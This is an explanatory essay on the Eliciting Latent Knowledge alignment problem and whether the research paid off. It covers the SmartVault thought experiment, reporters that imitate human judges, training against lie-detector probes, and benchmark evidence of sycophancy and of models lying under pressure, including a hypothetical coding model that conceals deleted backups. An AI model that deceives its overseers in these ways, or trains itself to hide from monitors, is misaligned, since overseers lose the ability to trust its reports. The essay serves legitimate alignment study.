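# Was Eliciting Latent Knowledge a Good Research Bet?

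## What eliciting latent knowledge means and how the research was meant to work

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows about a situation, even when people cannot check the answer. It belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, posed the problem under this name in December 2021, though other researchers had already described similar problems. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) tried a series of possible solutions on paper and trusted none of them to work in every case. Five years later, no solution has become a standard step in training commercial models, and researchers still disagree about whether the work was a good bet.

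The difficulty starts with how developers build AI. They train a neural network by gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts the network's numerical weights a little at a time to reduce the loss, a measure of error in its outputs. The network can come to represent facts that developers never wrote into it, because those facts help lower the loss, but nothing in the procedure makes it state them.

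### The vault, the camera and the reporter

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. The vault has so many sensors and moving parts that no person could operate it well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI operates it. People watch the room through a camera.

The AI is built around a predictor, which takes in what the camera has shown so far and a candidate sequence of actions, then forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out. People rate the forecasts, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. The system then searches through many action sequences and executes the one whose forecast gets the highest rating. The vault can use plans too complicated for anyone to follow, because people only have to judge the end result.

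But they are judging a video, and a plan can produce a good video by tampering with the camera. The blogger Scott Alexander's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives a simple example in which a thief tapes a photo of the diamond over the lens and leaves with the stone. The observers see a diamond and give a high rating, so training favours plans that help thieves do this. More cameras would make this harder, and ARC thought them sensible. But it did not want to depend on them, because a clever enough plan might fool them all, and because having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI seemed a bad position to be in.

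ELK starts from the fact that the predictor correctly forecasts the video even when the camera has been tampered with. Once the photo covers the lens, the camera keeps showing a diamond while the thief empties the pedestal. If the predictor's computation didn't take the photo into account, it would forecast an empty pedestal and be wrong. So its activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output, must contain information about the tampering, which is the latent knowledge. A person who could ask the predictor "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get an honest "no" would reject the plan without having to understand how the theft worked.

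Christiano and colleagues at ARC used "knows" loosely and did not claim to have a formal definition. They listed four signs that together make a strong case that a network knows the answer to a question: the question is about something concrete in the world, that thing has observable effects that people roughly understand, some feature of the network's computation correlates robustly with it, and this correlation is part of why the network's predictions are good.

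To get at this knowledge, ARC proposed adding a second output, or "head", to the network, called the reporter. The reporter shares all the computation the predictor uses to work out what is going on, and it answers questions in ordinary language. Training it requires questions with known answers, which people can supply only for situations they understand. The obvious first attempt, which ARC treats as the baseline, is to let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow everything it does, including some clumsy, easily spotted tampering. People label those cases and the reporter trains on the labels, in the hope that it will keep answering honestly when a much stronger AI runs the vault.

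### Two reporters with the same score

ARC saw some reason for that hope. The predictor already has an internal model of the situation, and translating that model into words may well be the most natural way to answer. A reporter that does this, which ARC called a *direct translator*, states what the predictor internally represents as true. But another reporter, the *human simulator*, fits the same training data. It uses the forecast video to work out what a person watching it would believe, and gives that as its answer.

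The two can tie. Suppose, for example, that a team collects 1,000 cases, each with the question "Is the diamond on the pedestal?", and the human labellers get every one right.

| Number of cases | What happens in the vault | What the camera shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | The diamond stays where it is | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 60 | A thief carries it off in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
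| 40 | A thief tapes a photo over the lens, crookedly | A photo with its edge showing | No | No | No |
| 1, after training | A thief takes it and feeds the camera a flawless recording | A diamond | None that anyone can trust | No | Yes |

Both reporters score 1,000 out of 1,000. They part only on the last case, which is the one that matters.

To put this in symbols, let *z* stand for the predictor's internal state, *v* for the video it forecasts and *a* for the actions. The direct translator computes some translation *T*(*z*). The human simulator computes *H*(*v*, *a*), the conclusion a person would draw from the video and the actions. People produced the labels by looking at the video and the actions, so the labels are also values of *H*(*v*, *a*). The team keeps only cases in which people are surely right, and in those cases *H*(*v*, *a*) equals *T*(*z*). Any loss that compares answers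 with labels is therefore the same for both reporters, however many cases of this kind the team adds.

Adding the flawless recording to the training set wouldn't help either. A person labelling it from the video would write "yes". The direct translator would answer "no" and match only 1,000 of the 1,001 labels, while the human simulator would match them all. Labelling errors always favour the human simulator in this way. If the recording had fooled the labellers in three of the original 1,000 cases, the direct translator would have scored 997 and the human simulator 1,000.

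Christiano and colleagues set such errors aside because they saw several ways to reduce them. Training could penalise an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than some alternative. An AI critic could show labellers how they might be wrong. Developers could find the few labels with an unusually large influence on the reporter and re-examine or discard them. None of these methods helps in the case with perfect labels, where the outcome depends on which of the two reporters gradient descent produces.

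### Two pictures of the world

To draw definite conclusions about which reporter the training would find, ARC needed a specific model of what goes on inside the predictor, and it used Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram in which each node stands for a fact that could take various values, each arrow shows that one fact depends on another, and numbers attached to the arrows give the probabilities. Inference means calculating the probabilities for the remaining nodes once some are known, such as the actions and the first part of the video.

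ARC's test case has two such nets. The predictor uses one, which gradient descent found because it forecasts videos well. The human labeller uses another, whose nodes represent things like diamonds, robbers and cameras. The predictor's net might have a node for every point in space, with a value saying what is at that point. The human's might have a single node for the diamond's location, with the values "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". Translation is simple in this example. The direct translator searches the points for the diamond and picks the human value that matches its position, and it does the same for every other human node it needs. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor's net, then runs inference in the human's net as if a person had just watched the video.

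*Ontology identification* is the task of finding the right correspondence between the two nets. An ontology is the set of concepts a person or system uses to describe the world. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short notice announcing the work, names this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. If the predictor works with atoms, "diamond" may correspond to a complicated function of millions of nodes. If it forecasts events from regularities in society that no human has noticed, its net may not represent individual people at all. ARC worried most about mismatches too messy to describe as higher-level or lower-level than human thought. It gave the example of large language models, where a good deal of the internal structure was unfamiliar to researchers, though they could recognise some of it.

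Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that real networks are not Bayes nets, but argued that a network might sometimes do something like this inference, and that it would be odd for a sound method to work on a messy real network but fail on a Bayes net. They were much less sure how much progress solving this simpler case would bring, and wrote that ontology identification might be 50% of the remaining difficulty or 5%. The other large difficulty they could see was a predictor that learns or searches for plans while it runs, so that some of the knowledge is in a second model inside the first.

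### The builder and the breaker

ARC worked on the problem without running experiments. Its method was a game with two roles, builder and breaker, and one researcher can play both. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a situation in which that training could produce a bad reporter. The builder may reply that the situation is inconsistent or could not arise, and the breaker then has to fill in details. If the situation holds up, the builder starts again with a new proposal. The game can end with a proposal that survives every attack anyone can think of and is ready for testing on real models. It can also end with a single test case that defeats every proposal, which would be a reason to doubt that the problem has a solution.

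The breaker's counterexample must also meet some conditions. The model must understand the question, give a plainly wrong answer, and have the knowledge to answer correctly. A thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is a fair case, but someone replacing the diamond's atoms one by one over many years is not, because the right answer would be unclear. ARC called this restricted problem "narrow" elicitation and thought that even solving this might be enough for safety, since a person mostly needs to know whether people are alive and well and the cameras are working.

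Several rounds of the game tried to improve the training data. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then writes the labels. The camera's software might have a hundred flaws. The operator exploits number 9, but the observers think to check only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates the observers gets this case wrong, so training favours the direct translator. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates an ideally thorough observer who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter matches every label and fails only on tricks that no human would have thought of.

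The builder next gives people AI assistants to widen their understanding. The breaker replies that gradient descent may pick up facts using far less compute than anything resembling science would need to explain them. For example, a model that predicts how proteins fold could take much less compute to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. The third idea is *imitative generalisation*, a search for the change to the human's own picture of the world that would let people predict the videos best. But the best picture may contain no node for "diamond", and then people can label only the video itself.

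If data cannot separate the direct translator from the human simulator, a regulariser might. A regulariser is a penalty, added to the loss, on some feature of the network other than its answers. Penalising complexity favours the direct translator only while its dictionary is simpler than the human simulator's model of a person. The dictionary grows with the predictor and the model of the person does not, so for a large enough predictor the penalty favours the wrong reporter. Christiano and colleagues also tried penalising reporters that go on working when someone alters the predictor's internals. Alexander compares this to giving a suspect translator of Chinese a recording in Japanese and seeing whether the translations keep coming. A dishonest reporter can pass this test by memorising what the real predictor looks like and producing nonsense for any other, which is easy when the predictor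 is simple to describe.

The game weakened two ideas without ruling them out. The first was that a penalty on computing time might favour the direct translator, because it can reuse the hard inference the predictor has already done, whereas a human simulator must do its own. The breaker replied that inference in the human net may not be hard enough on the training cases for the saving to matter, and ARC granted that a cleverly built dataset might change that. The second was that checking a reporter's answers against one another across many situations might make consistent lying more work than honesty. ARC suspected that a cheating strategy always exists, but said its own argument for this was far from conclusive. ARC therefore finished with neither a solution nor a proof that none exists, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

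### Why ARC aimed at the worst case

Under the *worst-case standard*, a method fails if it breaks in any plausible case, however unlikely. ARC gave two kinds of reasons for this severe standard.

ARC wanted a method that works in the worst case partly because relying on anything less could be dangerous. A method that works on AI of roughly human ability may stop working soon afterwards, particularly if it depends on people being able to catch the AI out. There may be little warning, and if progress is fast there may be no time to invent a replacement. Christiano and colleagues noted that some people expect ordinary training to produce honest reporters, even in very capable systems. Others expect weaker AI systems, which people can still supervise, to help solve the problem before stronger ones arrive. ARC granted that either might happen but did not want to rely on them. It also argued that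 even a failed search for a worst-case method would help both groups by showing where training is likely to go wrong and what to measure.

The other reasons concern speed. Christiano's earlier essay *My research methodology* argues that the harder goal can be easier to work on. Finding one story in which an algorithm fails takes less effort than describing how it behaves in general. Researchers can use toy cases, because a method meant to work everywhere must work there too. They can also proceed without knowing what future AI will look like. Christiano and colleagues add that they could test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to program one, and that the models of 2021 were too weak to show some of the failures that worried them.

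Much depends on what counts as "plausible". In one of the essay's examples, a proposed method fails because an AI predicts the world by simulating it atom by atom. This story proved implausible because the computer running the simulation is part of the world, so it would have to simulate itself in full detail. Christiano then found a milder version, in which the AI reasons in rough but alien concepts. That version held up, so the objection to the method still stood. A good counterexample therefore has to withstand some scrutiny, but the researcher still decides whether it is plausible, and the essay acknowledges that the stories get stranger as they get more specific.

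*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, an essay by an admirer of the game, points out that the builder could instead defend a claim about probabilities, in which case an unlikely counterexample would count for less. A commenter on the essay raised a more basic objection, that each time a researcher treats a speculative danger as decisive, whole families of simple methods are ruled out, until only a few contorted solutions are left to search. The commenter's example was that rewarding a pretrained agent for approaching a diamond may simply teach it to value diamonds, and experiments could narrow down when that happens. The essay's author replied that the builder is free to make that argument, and the rules as ARC wrote them do allow it. Under the worst-case standard, though, the builder would have to show that the bad outcome cannot plausibly occur, and an experiment on today's models can rarely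 show that about future ones.

### From a paper method to a commercial model

Unlike a chatbot, the SmartVault searches over plans by predicting videos. Christiano and colleagues chose it as the cleanest case, but they say the problem applies almost unchanged to any system trained by gradient descent that has picked up knowledge useful for its task. In a commercial language model, post-training is the natural stage to deal with the problem.

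A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Post-training is everything that comes after, and it shapes how the model behaves for users. It typically combines supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, according to *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect what data a model has trained on. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) writes that fine-tuning on example answers teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste through a learned judge, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches judgement through a program, such as a test that the model's code must pass. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that developers keep updating the preference data, safety policies and reward models.

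The learned judge closely resembles the part of the SmartVault that imitates human ratings. In the classic version, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. When a program can check the result, the human simulator loses its advantage, at least on the cases checked, but the SmartVault's difficulty returns when only a person's or another model's opinion is available. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes current post-training in ARC's terms, with raters and automated graders who cannot fully convey the feedback that developers would like to give. Training can push a model towards agreeable answers even without human raters. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*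 (2026) reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement, siding with the user for the sake of it, more than doubled in the language model OLMo-3-7B after the preference stage, although a simple heuristic and AI models had supplied the preferences. Agreeing too readily does not make a model a human simulator in ARC's sense, but the result does show training moving a model towards what its listener already believes.

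A *path to production* is a plausible route by which a research method becomes a routine part of building or running a commercial model. ARC's formal statement of the problem already includes most of what a developer would require. Starting from the model the developer would have trained anyway, a solution must produce a version that can also answer questions and takes a similar amount of computation to train. That version must run about as fast and do its ordinary task about as well when nobody is asking it questions. It must also never give an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than another. The conditions on computation, speed and performance are there because a developer under competitive pressure would drop a reporter that made the product slow or bad at its task.

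If a training method had survived the breaker, the next stage would have been engineering. In his essay, Christiano expects this applied work to exceed the theory by orders of magnitude, even if the theory succeeds completely. Researchers would have had to write and debug the code, collect the datasets, adapt the idea to training runs messier than the ones in the argument, and measure the overhead, since a method that multiplies costs by 1.01 is far more practical than one that multiplies them by 101. Developers could then have trained the reporter during post-training, on questions with trustworthy answers and with whatever penalty the theoretical work had produced. The reporter would answer questions about a proposed action before the system took it, and a bad answer would block the action. ARC hoped eventually to build the answers into the reward as well, so that training would no longer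 favour plans that merely look good.

An appendix describes what ARC would have done if someone had handed it a powerful AI before any of this was ready. It would have trained many reporters, with different penalties and different data, and treated an action as problematic if any of them reported tampering. The reasoning is that a reporter that fails in a new situation is most likely saying what a human would say, so an alarming answer that no human would have given deserves attention even if only one reporter gives it. This approach needs no theoretical breakthrough, and it is the closest thing in the document to something a company could have tried immediately. But using many reporters increases false alarms. If each of ten reporters raised a false alarm on 5% of safe actions, independently of the others, about 40% of safe actions would set off at least one alarm. According to the appendix,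 the argument also fails if training ever rewards reporters for alarming answers or for disagreeing with one another. Christiano and colleagues thought the approach might well work in practice for ontology identification, but would almost certainly break down in large models that had learned to run searches of their own.

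## What should count as success

No developer has made ELK a standard step in training. The bet has therefore failed so far by the most obvious measure, but that does not settle whether it was a good bet.

### Good bets that lose

Suppose a project costs $1 million and has a one in ten chance of producing something worth $30 million. Its expected return is $3 million, so a funder who can afford the loss should fund it, even though nine times in ten the funder will get nothing back. Judging the decision means looking at what the funder could have known at the time, including the odds, the stakes and what else the money could have bought.

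The outcome of a research bet is often only weak evidence of how good its odds were. Suppose that in December 2021 one researcher gave ELK a 20% chance of producing a usable method within five years, another gave it 2%, and no usable method appeared in that time. The first researcher had given that result an 80% chance and the second 98%, so someone who began by trusting them equally should now favour the second by only about 55 to 45.

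Christiano, who returned to ARC as its executive director in 2026, defends its current work as a gamble in *Returning to ARC* (2026). He gives the work's riskier technical assumption less than even odds, but argues that if every safety project with similar resources were as promising, some of them would succeed. This is likely if the projects are independent, since ten projects with a one in ten chance each have a 65% chance of at least one success. However, projects that share an assumption tend to fail together. Christiano also thinks that if the work is going to fail, there is a good chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, so it risks less time and effort than a project that could go on failing for a decade.

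This reasoning can excuse any failed long shot, since its backers can always reply that the odds were long. The defence is useful only if results short of complete success could count for or against the research.

### Five tests

The most demanding test is whether a developer makes the method a regular step in training the models it sells. Good evidence would be a technical report describing the step, continued use over several generations of models, and a comparison of the same model trained with and without it. But companies publish little about how they train their models, so outsiders can miss a method that is in use. They can also give a method too much credit if developers would soon have found something equivalent anyway.

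A method may also be useful elsewhere in development. An auditor might check a model before release with a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true. A company might run the same probe on live traffic. Success here depends on whether the probe changed anything, for instance by finding a flaw that ordinary testing had missed or making the company delay a release. A mere mention of a probe in a safety report is much weaker evidence. Researchers were also training probes well before 2021, so not every probe can be credited to ELK.

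Better concepts count as a success when they let people measure something they used to confuse with something else. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) did this for lying in *The MASK Benchmark*. They first give a model a reason to lie about a fact, for example by asking it to draft a press statement. Then they ask about the same fact neutrally, several times, to establish what the model believes. If what it said under pressure contradicts that belief, it has lied, whether or not the belief is correct. Many earlier "honesty" tests mostly measured whether models knew the facts.

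ELK depends on the same gap between what a model knows and what it says, but the resemblance doesn't prove influence. Ren and colleagues took their definition of lying from existing philosophical work, and ARC was not alone in writing about honest AI in 2021. An experiment that nobody would have designed without ELK would prove influence, as would a researcher who traces the idea to it. The benchmark also doesn't cover ELK's hard case, since a model that gave the same false answer in both settings would count as honest but mistaken.

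A failed search can still be worthwhile if we learn from it why the problem is hard. ARC's counterexamples would count as this kind of success if they led someone to drop a method that would have failed, or if an experiment later produced a failure that ARC had predicted in one of them. On its own, a counterexample shows only that a method could fail under certain assumptions, which trained networks may never meet. It is also hard to tell whether a problem remains unsolved because it is hard or because people have approached it badly.

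The research could also count as a success by providing a backup in case current methods fail. A backup has value if current methods might fail, if the backup might then work, and if the two would not fail for the same reason. Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that current methods break down before broadly superhuman AI, and he calls ARC's approach the most promising single backup. He argues that other alignment research is highly correlated. For example, if capable models always learn to do whatever training rewards, every attempt to prevent this by adjusting the training would fail. Slowing AI down would probably give researchers months or years, but they would spend much of that time on emergencies, so he wants some of the thinking done beforehand.

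Insurance is also the easiest of these benefits to claim, because nothing can refute it while current methods still work. In the comments on his essay, Christiano says one of the main arguments against a project like ARC is that existing methods might be good enough in principle, but AI might still take over because companies applied them badly. In that case, improving the existing methods would have done more good than preparing a substitute.

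### The case for adoption

A researcher who wants a method in production has to run it on real models, which exposes mistakes that an argument on paper can hide. Christiano's career is an example. From 2017 to 2020 he worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a kind of post-training in which a reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he recalls planning to finish a language-model version in the first half of 2018 and to prototype a more ambitious method by the end of that year. Both timelines were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. He also expected methods in which AI systems debate each other, or break hard questions into easier ones, to start working on models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he was off by about two orders of magnitude.

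The essay makes a more general case for building things. Researchers can argue that RLHF will eventually fail in some way, but they learn more by building it and watching what happens. They also persuade more people, because a proposal to fix a speculative flaw in RLHF sounds weak if nobody has yet built RLHF or seen the flaw.

A lie detector with low error rates can also produce mostly false alarms in production. Suppose a detector catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, which would look excellent in a paper. If one answer in a thousand is a lie, a million answers contain 1,000 lies, and the detector catches 950 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 honest answers, so more than nine alarms in ten are false. A company that has to pay people to investigate those alarms will soon decide whether the detector is worth keeping. Adoption therefore shows whether developers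 think a detector is worth the money, delay and inconvenience, which a published accuracy figure doesn't show.

### The case against it

Developers cannot adopt a method for future models before those models exist. Judged by adoption, RLHF would have failed in its early years. In mid-2017 Christiano and a colleague tried it on the language models of the time, and the results didn't look promising enough to scale up. Five years later OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. Supporters of ELK can defend it the same way, but not indefinitely. Christiano suspects that AI will change less between now and broadly superhuman systems than it did in the past ten years. If he is right, a method meant for those systems ought to show some results on current models.

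Another objection is that developers adopt what improves their products, which may not be what makes them safe. An alignment tax is what a developer gives up, in cost or performance, to make a model safer. *The case for a negative alignment tax* recommends looking for safety methods that make models more capable instead, and its leading example is RLHF. In the best case it imagines, a method would remove the danger and be so useful that no competitor could do without it. That would be good, but a method can also spread just because it is useful, without removing the danger. Customers may not notice any benefit from an honest reporter that mainly reveals rare, well-hidden problems.

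Some methods may also lose their value when developers train on them. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A commenter on Christiano's RLHF essay applied this to probes with a thought experiment. Developers train one model with a reward from probes that read truthfulness in its activations, then train a second model to copy the first one's outputs without using probes. The two models give the same answers, but the commenter would expect the first to get a higher truthfulness reading because its training rewarded that reading directly. Researchers have since trained models against lie detectors to see when such training makes the detectors less useful.

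Developers can train against a probe without making it part of the reward. If they keep adjusting the training until the alarms stop, they select models that don't set off the probe, and some of those may just be better at hiding things. A careful company might therefore keep a good probe out of training and use it only for audits. That probe would fail the adoption test. The test is a fairer measure of ARC's full ambition, which is a method that stays reliable even when developers train against it.

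### RLHF after adoption

Wide adoption of an alignment method is weak evidence that it will work on superhuman models, and RLHF is an example. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* says that all the labs use RLHF and its variants to align their models. The essay adds that RLHF works fairly well now but probably won't scale to superhuman models, because people won't be able to judge their behaviour reliably. ELK was meant to address that problem.

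Christiano still thinks his work on RLHF was worth doing because it solved basic problems, gave researchers realistic failures to study, and was preparation for methods such as debate. His critics reply that it made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano's "wild guess" was that this work and his work on early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. One commenter put the effect of ChatGPT alone at the equivalent of $10 billion of extra investment in AI and credited RLHF with most of its success. The two agreed that this might add 2–5% to a year's total. But Christiano thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while the commenter's estimate was closer to 8 to 16 weeks.

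Much of this depends on what companies would have done without RLHF. Christiano believed that training on good example conversations would have worked nearly as well. He had seen only modest differences between OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and only the second was trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model. The commenter pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which had apparently not had RLHF and behaved too badly to be a viable product. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it poorly. Neither comparison reliably isolates the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may also have changed the training data between its two models, as other commenters noted, and outsiders were guessing about how Sydney was trained.

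Another critic argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because companies would have developed it anyway, or did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano answered that doing something sooner and better does make a difference, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. In reply, *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, accepts that timing matters but draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that small early advances can compound and bring forward the date by which alignment has to be solved. It adds that if every alignment researcher dismisses their own contribution as minor, the contributions add up. Christiano had also argued that holding RLHF back would let people underestimate AI and cause a more abrupt jump later. Conjecture replied that showing people what existing models can do is hard to separate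 from making AI more capable.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks the problem goes beyond RLHF. When one company develops techniques to make its models safe, others can reuse them to build less safe models more cheaply. He thinks the central danger is the power that superintelligent AI would give to anyone who has it, and that aligning individual models does little to address this danger.

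Newer work hasn't ended the dispute. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on a set of beneficial traits improved its models' alignment more broadly, which somewhat supports methods descended from RLHF. But a model that had only learned what evaluators like would also behave well under evaluation. A critic commenting on *Returning to ARC* argued that today's models behave much as one would expect if companies had used reinforcement learning purely to make them useful.

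### Safety scores and capability

Benchmark scores might show whether a method makes models safer, even if adoption can't. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested in *Safetywashing* how far safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability. They put the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks in a matrix *B* and rescaled each column to mean 0 and variance 1. They then found the first principal component, *PC*₁, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation. Each model's capability score is its entry in *B* · *PC*₁. They used Spearman correlation to compare the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

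"Safetywashing" found that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined tracked capability closely. The correlation with capability was 78.7% for MT-Bench and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, two tests of how much people like a model's answers, which is close to what RLHF trains for. For comparison, capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. More capable models tended to score worse on sycophancy (−66.8%) and on resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A company can therefore raise some safety scores just by training a bigger model, and the paper uses the word "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as safety progress.

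The figures compare different models, so they cannot show whether a technique makes a particular model safer. They also depend on the metric. For two measures of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, the correlations with accuracy were 95.5% and 20.1%.

The paper also concludes that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to safety research and that measurement should replace it. Its data don't support such a broad claim. Ren and colleagues left out transparency and anomaly detection, the areas closest to ELK, because these had no well-established benchmarks. They also listed the distinction between truthfulness and honesty among "dubious intuitive arguments". A year later, several of the same researchers built *The MASK Benchmark* on that distinction. It was a good distinction, although it took measurement to show that. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training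 correlated positively with accuracy (87.3%) and negatively with honesty (−59.9%).

Later studies suggest that safety scores are even harder to interpret. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often rank models differently. Benchmarks on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour agreed more closely with capability tests than with one another. In one analysis, whether an AI judge did the scoring was a better predictor of the similarity between benchmarks than their subject was. But *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) finds that alignment behaviours such as honesty and resistance to manipulation form one general factor. Shared scoring methods might explain part of that factor.

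*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents. On one, models have to spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents at work, and always answering "unsafe" scored 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models tested. Two of the benchmarks appeared to trade off against each other when seven models were compared, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 with 18 models.

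No safety score can replace the five tests. RLHF fully passes one of them and has a mixed record on the others.

| Test | RLHF | ELK |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption into training | Yes, in some form at all the leading developers | Has any developer trained a commercial model with a method that came out of this work? |
| Use elsewhere in development | Some: it produces realistic failures for researchers to study | Has an audit or monitor built on it changed what a developer did? |
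| Better concepts | Some: debate and related proposals build on learning a reward from costly human judgement | Did it lead anyone to measure something they would otherwise have missed? |
| Knowledge of why the problem is hard | Some: building it corrected forecasts and exposed failures | Did a counterexample predict a failure in a real network, or save someone from a doomed method? |
| Insurance | Little: it is one of the methods whose failure people want to insure against | If current methods failed, would it work, and would it be ready in time? |

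## What the concepts added to the study of deception and honesty

ELK's vocabulary distinguishes a model's knowledge, its answers, and what the person judging those answers can see. Suppose a coding model writes a program that deletes old backups. A reviewer who has read only a summary of the program, which omits the deletion, asks the model whether the backups are safe. The model's activations represent the deletion, but if training has rewarded answers that reviewers agree with, the model may answer "yes" because that is what this reviewer would conclude.

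An accuracy test compares the answer with the facts, and an honesty test compares it with what the model knows. The model fails both tests, but neither failure explains why it gave that answer. The reviewer's limited view explains the answer and lets us predict that the model will also go wrong on other questions this reviewer would get wrong.

### Misleading people without meaning to

A human simulator repeats people's mistakes of every kind, without trying to make anyone believe anything. Those mistakes include false alarms, which a liar covering for a thief would have no reason to raise. If a glitch made the pedestal look empty while the diamond sat safely on it, a person might conclude that a thief had taken it, and the human simulator would report a theft.

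The danger comes from the SmartVault's search for highly rated plans. If the reporter confirms whatever the camera shows, plans that fool the camera keep their high ratings. People end up deceived, although no part of the system has deception as its goal.

ARC deliberately left intent out. Christiano and colleagues wanted questions about objective features of the outside world, such as whether a camera shows what is really in the room, because people understand such features well. It is much harder to settle whether an AI is "lying" or what it is "trying" to do. ARC listed the definition of "honesty" among the problems it was not working on.

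ARC's examples show which questions qualify. Suppose an AI represents a chair as a pattern in constantly changing physical fields. If a person asks whether this is the same chair as a minute ago, the AI should still answer "yes", because the chair looks the same as a result of being the same chair. If someone has swapped it for a lookalike, the claim that nothing has happened to the chair is plainly false, whatever concepts the AI uses for matter. But if the AI attributes flu to viruses and its users blame miasma, or bad air, ARC would not count a wrong answer about miasma as a failure, because the users' idea of miasma is too vague for most such questions to have a clear answer.

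The drawback of this choice is that a reporter could answer every such question correctly without revealing anything about the AI's motives. ARC thought people could manage without that information, because they can reject a plan that involves tampering whatever the AI's reasons for proposing it.

### Lying under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark*, by contrast, includes intent in its definition of lying. Ren and colleagues count a statement that contradicts the model's belief as a lie only if the model also intends someone to believe it. They write scenarios in which a false answer would plausibly mislead somebody, but don't test for intent separately. For yes-or-no facts, they also check the model's belief with two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record no belief and count no lie.

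Ten prominent models of early 2025 lied in between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of scenarios. Some evidence supports calling these responses lies. When Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o follow-up questions designed to remove the pressure, its own account of whether it had lied agreed with the benchmark in 83.6% of the clear cases.

Neutral questions cannot expose a human simulator, because it gives the same answer with or without pressure. In 27% of the benchmark's private test set, neutral questions aren't needed to find out what the model believes, because its instructions contain the relevant facts, according to Scale Labs' *MASK*, the benchmark's leaderboard page.

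A model that puts other priorities ahead of honesty probably needs a different remedy from a human simulator. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty scores of two small Llama 2 models by 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points, so other priorities were part of the problem. A human simulator given the same instruction could work out what a person would take for an honest answer and give that.

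### How much later papers owe to ELK

A paper may cite ELK as background, which shows little more than awareness of it. It may use ELK's distinction in its design, so that part of the experiment exists because of the human simulator. Or it may reach a result that its authors would have missed without ELK, and only this would make ELK's concepts indispensable.

*The MASK Benchmark*, the best-known measurement of the gap between what models believe and what they state, does none of them. It cites *Truthful AI* (2021), a long paper on developing and governing AI that does not lie, but it does not cite the ELK report.

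**Weak-to-strong generalisation.** Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an early OpenAI study, asked what a strong model learns from a supervisor less capable than itself. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do. Their measure was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

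PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Here the student is the large model trained on the weak labels, and the ceiling is the same model trained on correct ones. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 0.5. GPT-4 typically reached a PGR of about 0.5 on language tasks with a GPT-2-level supervisor, and adding a loss term that encouraged confident answers raised it to nearly 0.8. The students recovered much less of the gap when predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, the task that matters most for RLHF.

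Burns and colleagues cite ELK as related work and use the human simulator to describe a possible failure, in which the student learns to predict the supervisor's answers, including the errors. They measured how far this happened and found that students did copy some of the errors. On language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but nobody could identify that moment without the correct answers. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, which surprised the researchers.

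Burns and colleagues warned against relying on this result, although it looks like good news for anyone worried about human simulators. They pointed out that their student models had never learned to imitate small models, whereas future models will have learned from a great deal of human writing and may find human errors easy to predict. ELK was most useful here because it gave researchers a reason to distrust an encouraging result.

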